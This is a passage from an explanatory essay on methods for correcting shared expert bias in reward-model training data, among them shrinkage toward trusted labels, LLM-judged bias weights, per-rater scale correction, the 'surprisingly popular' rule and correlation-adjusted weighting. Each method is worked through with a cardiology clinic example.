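The 100 trusted cases show how far the clinicians are from the truth, and the 10,000 decisions correct for the small sample being slightly unrepresentative. The estimate is right on average, but the 100 trusted cases limit its precision, however many more decisions the system collects.

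Frankel and colleagues accept a little bias in exchange for less random error. Their method moves the estimate only part of the way from the biased labels to the trusted ones. With unlimited biased labels, the best fraction is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the bias, n is the number of trusted labels, and S is the variance in the trusted labels that the biased labels cannot predict. With B = 0.18, S = 0.2 and n = 100, a is 0.94, so about one percentage point of the bias remains. With B = 0.02, a is only 0.17, because a full correction would add more random error than the bias it removes. (In training, the method applies this calculation to gradients, which determine how each step changes the model, and estimates a along the way.)

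Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier methods of this kind when human labels are scarce, in experiments with language models of up to about 3 billion parameters. Whether the method limits a shared expert error depends on who supplies the trusted answers. If a panel of cardiologists supplies them and makes the same mistake as the clinicians, B and a will both appear to be close to zero, and the model will learn almost entirely from the biased decisions.

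The method can also undercorrect an error that affects few patients. In the imagined clinic where 50 of 1,000 patients need a cardiologist, a random sample of 100 contains about five of them. If clinicians wrongly keep 80% of these patients in primary care and treat everyone else correctly, the overall bias is only 0.04. With the same S and n, a is 0.44, and more than half of the error remains. A developer who suspects such an error should collect a separate trusted sample for those patients.

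### Asking a language model which choices look biased

Trusted answers are expensive, and a language model can read a million decisions cheaply. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use one to estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced a person's choice. The choice then gets the weight

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

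where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply the weight falls around it. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.05, and one with D = 0.2 gets 0.95. The language model judges the answer that the person chose, and not just the question, so somebody who avoids a common trap keeps nearly full weight.

The method can overcome an error that most annotators share. In the main test, simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four, across 29 types of cognitive bias. After ordinary training, the model had learned the majority's preference and chose the correct answer less than 2% of the time. With the new weights, it chose correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before either kind of training.

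The weighting works only if the judge detects the error. The weights improved accuracy by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four types where the judge did little better than chance.

This method also needed some known answers. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types for which the judge consistently misidentified the biased answer, and reversed its ratings for those types. They also used examples with known answers to choose k and θ. Without such examples, a judge that shares the experts' error would increase the effect of that error. With the weights above, if three quarters of clinicians' choices are wrong, a judge that detects the error gives the correct choices 87% of the total weight. A judge that shares the error would rate the correct choices as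 biased, and the wrong ones would get 98%.

Horter and colleagues tested an unreliable judge by adding random errors to its ratings. The weighting still did more good than harm when the judge was right only 57% of the time. But a shared belief pushes the ratings in one direction, unlike random errors, which affect right and wrong choices alike. For example, a language model that had learned cardiology from the guidelines of 2020 would probably have rated omitting a beta-blocker after a heart attack as the mistake.

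A developer who can already name the error needs such a judge less. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweights existing comparisons to reduce specified biases in a reward model, and BA-DPO gives a declared bias its own term.

### Correcting how each rater uses a scale

Some disagreement between experts is only about numbers. One rater gives good answers 95 out of 100 and another rarely goes above 70. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by fitting a slope and an offset for each rater:

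score = slope × reward + offset + random error

Both are hard to estimate for someone who has rated only a few answers, so the method blends each rater's own estimate with the average for all raters. The rater's own estimate gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance between raters and V is the uncertainty in that rater's estimate. If τ² is 4 and V is 1, the blend is 80% the rater's own estimate and 20% the average.

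This correction reduced the typical error in predicting the scores of 1,394 raters from 25.5 to 23.3 points (8.58%) on PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of AI answers. It did not change which of two answers the model preferred, so accuracy on that task stayed at 68.3%. Raj proves that the correction cannot change these preferences as long as every slope is positive, because stretching or shifting a scale leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

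The correction therefore does not remove an error that all raters share. Suppose one rater gives a wrong answer 90 and the right one 70, and another gives them 55 and 45. The correction makes their ratings comparable, but both raters still prefer the wrong answer. The only extra information the method uses is who gave each rating, which can show how raters differ but not what they have in common.

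### Asking experts what their colleagues would say

Sometimes a minority of experts know the right answer and also know that most of their colleagues would get it wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use this in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then select the answer that is "surprisingly popular", meaning that more people give it than the group predicted.

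Suppose that 100 clinicians consider the same patient. Forty choose the SGLT2 inhibitor and expect 25% of their colleagues to do the same. The other 60 choose a referral and expect 15% to choose the drug. The average prediction for the drug is

0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 15% = 19%

The drug's actual share is 40%, so the rule selects the drug even though most clinicians would refer. The reasoning is that a clinician who has read the recent trials usually also knows the older view and expects to be outnumbered, while a clinician who knows only the older view expects nearly everyone to share it. Both therefore predict low support for the better-informed answer. Across experiments that included questions about state capitals and skin lesions, Prelec and colleagues found that the rule produced about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

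The rule might even select the lone dissenter's answer in the earlier example of ten clinicians, though not reliably. That answer has 10% support. If the other nine clinicians expect 5% of colleagues to give it and the dissenter expects 10%, the average prediction is 5.5%, and the rule selects the dissenter's answer because its actual support is higher than predicted. If the nine expect 12% instead, the average is 11.8%, and the rule selects the majority's wrong answer.

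If every clinician makes the mistake, there is no informed minority to find. When all 100 choose referral and expect 95% to do so, referral is more popular than predicted, so the rule selects it. The rule can also select a wrong minority view. If the 40 clinicians preferred the drug because of a misleading conference talk that they knew most of their colleagues had not heard, they could give the same answers and predictions as clinicians who had read good trials.

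Records of accepts and overrides don't include clinicians' predictions of how often their colleagues override the advice, so a clinic would have to ask for them. It should ask before showing clinicians the actual rate, because those who have seen it could just repeat it.

### Capping the weight of the most capable experts

A developer who has none of this extra information can still limit the damage from one group's error. Each group's bias affects the learned reward roughly in proportion to that group's share of the influence. Suppose either the more capable or the less capable clinicians may have a bias as large as 2, and the developer does not know which. The error could be as large as 1.6 if the more capable group has 80% of the influence, but no larger than 1 if each group has half. Capping the more capable group's share at one half therefore minimizes the worst-case error.

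The cap has to apply to the group's total influence. In the example of 100 clinicians, the 20 most capable already had about half of the total influence under equal weights, so this cap would allow no expertise weighting. In the example of suppression bias, it would give the 15 clinicians who accept the drug as much total influence as the 35 who override it. That is an improvement, but not enough to restore the right recommendation. No cap helps if both groups have the same bias.

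### Lowering the weight of experts who err together

A cap does not depend on whether the experts in a group make the same mistakes. A more precise adjustment, based on Clemen and Winkler's formula for the value of a panel, would divide the weight of each of n similar experts by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors.

For the ten clinicians, we can calculate ρ from the accuracies. Each of the nine who share the false belief is wrong in 10% of the ordinary cases, which make up 80% of the total, and in 90% of the difficult ones. Each is therefore wrong 26% of the time, and any two of them are wrong together in

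0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 17%

of cases. If their errors were independent, this would be 0.26², or 6.8%. The correlation is

(0.17 − 0.068) / (0.26 × 0.74) ≈ 0.53

so the adjustment divides each of the nine weights by about 5.3, and together the nine count as 1.7 clinicians. The table shows what a reward model would learn about the difficult cases, with the log-odds of each clinician's accuracy as the starting weight where accuracy counts:

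| How the developer sets the weights | Weighted share of choices for the wrong action |
|---|---|
| Equally | 82% |
| By true accuracy | 75% |
| By error correlation | 60% |
| By true accuracy and error correlation | 46% |

Only the last version, which combines both adjustments, learns the right action. With only the discount for shared error, nine people who nearly always err together still count for slightly more than one person, and the dissenter's better record alone cannot outweigh nine separate votes.

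Both adjustments need cases with known answers. If the developer rates accuracy by agreement with the learned reward, the nine get the higher ratings, and the wrong action still has 73% of the weighted choices after the adjustment for correlation. Adjusting for the correlation between the clinicians' decisions, rather than between their errors, does not solve this because it also penalises good clinicians for agreeing on the right answer.

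The last version's margin is also small. If the developer's estimate of ρ were below about 0.41 instead of 0.53, the wrong action would again score higher. An estimate for a pair of clinicians from 50 test cases could easily be off by that much. She should therefore repeat the fit across the plausible range of correlations and look for evidence about patients wherever the recommendation changes.
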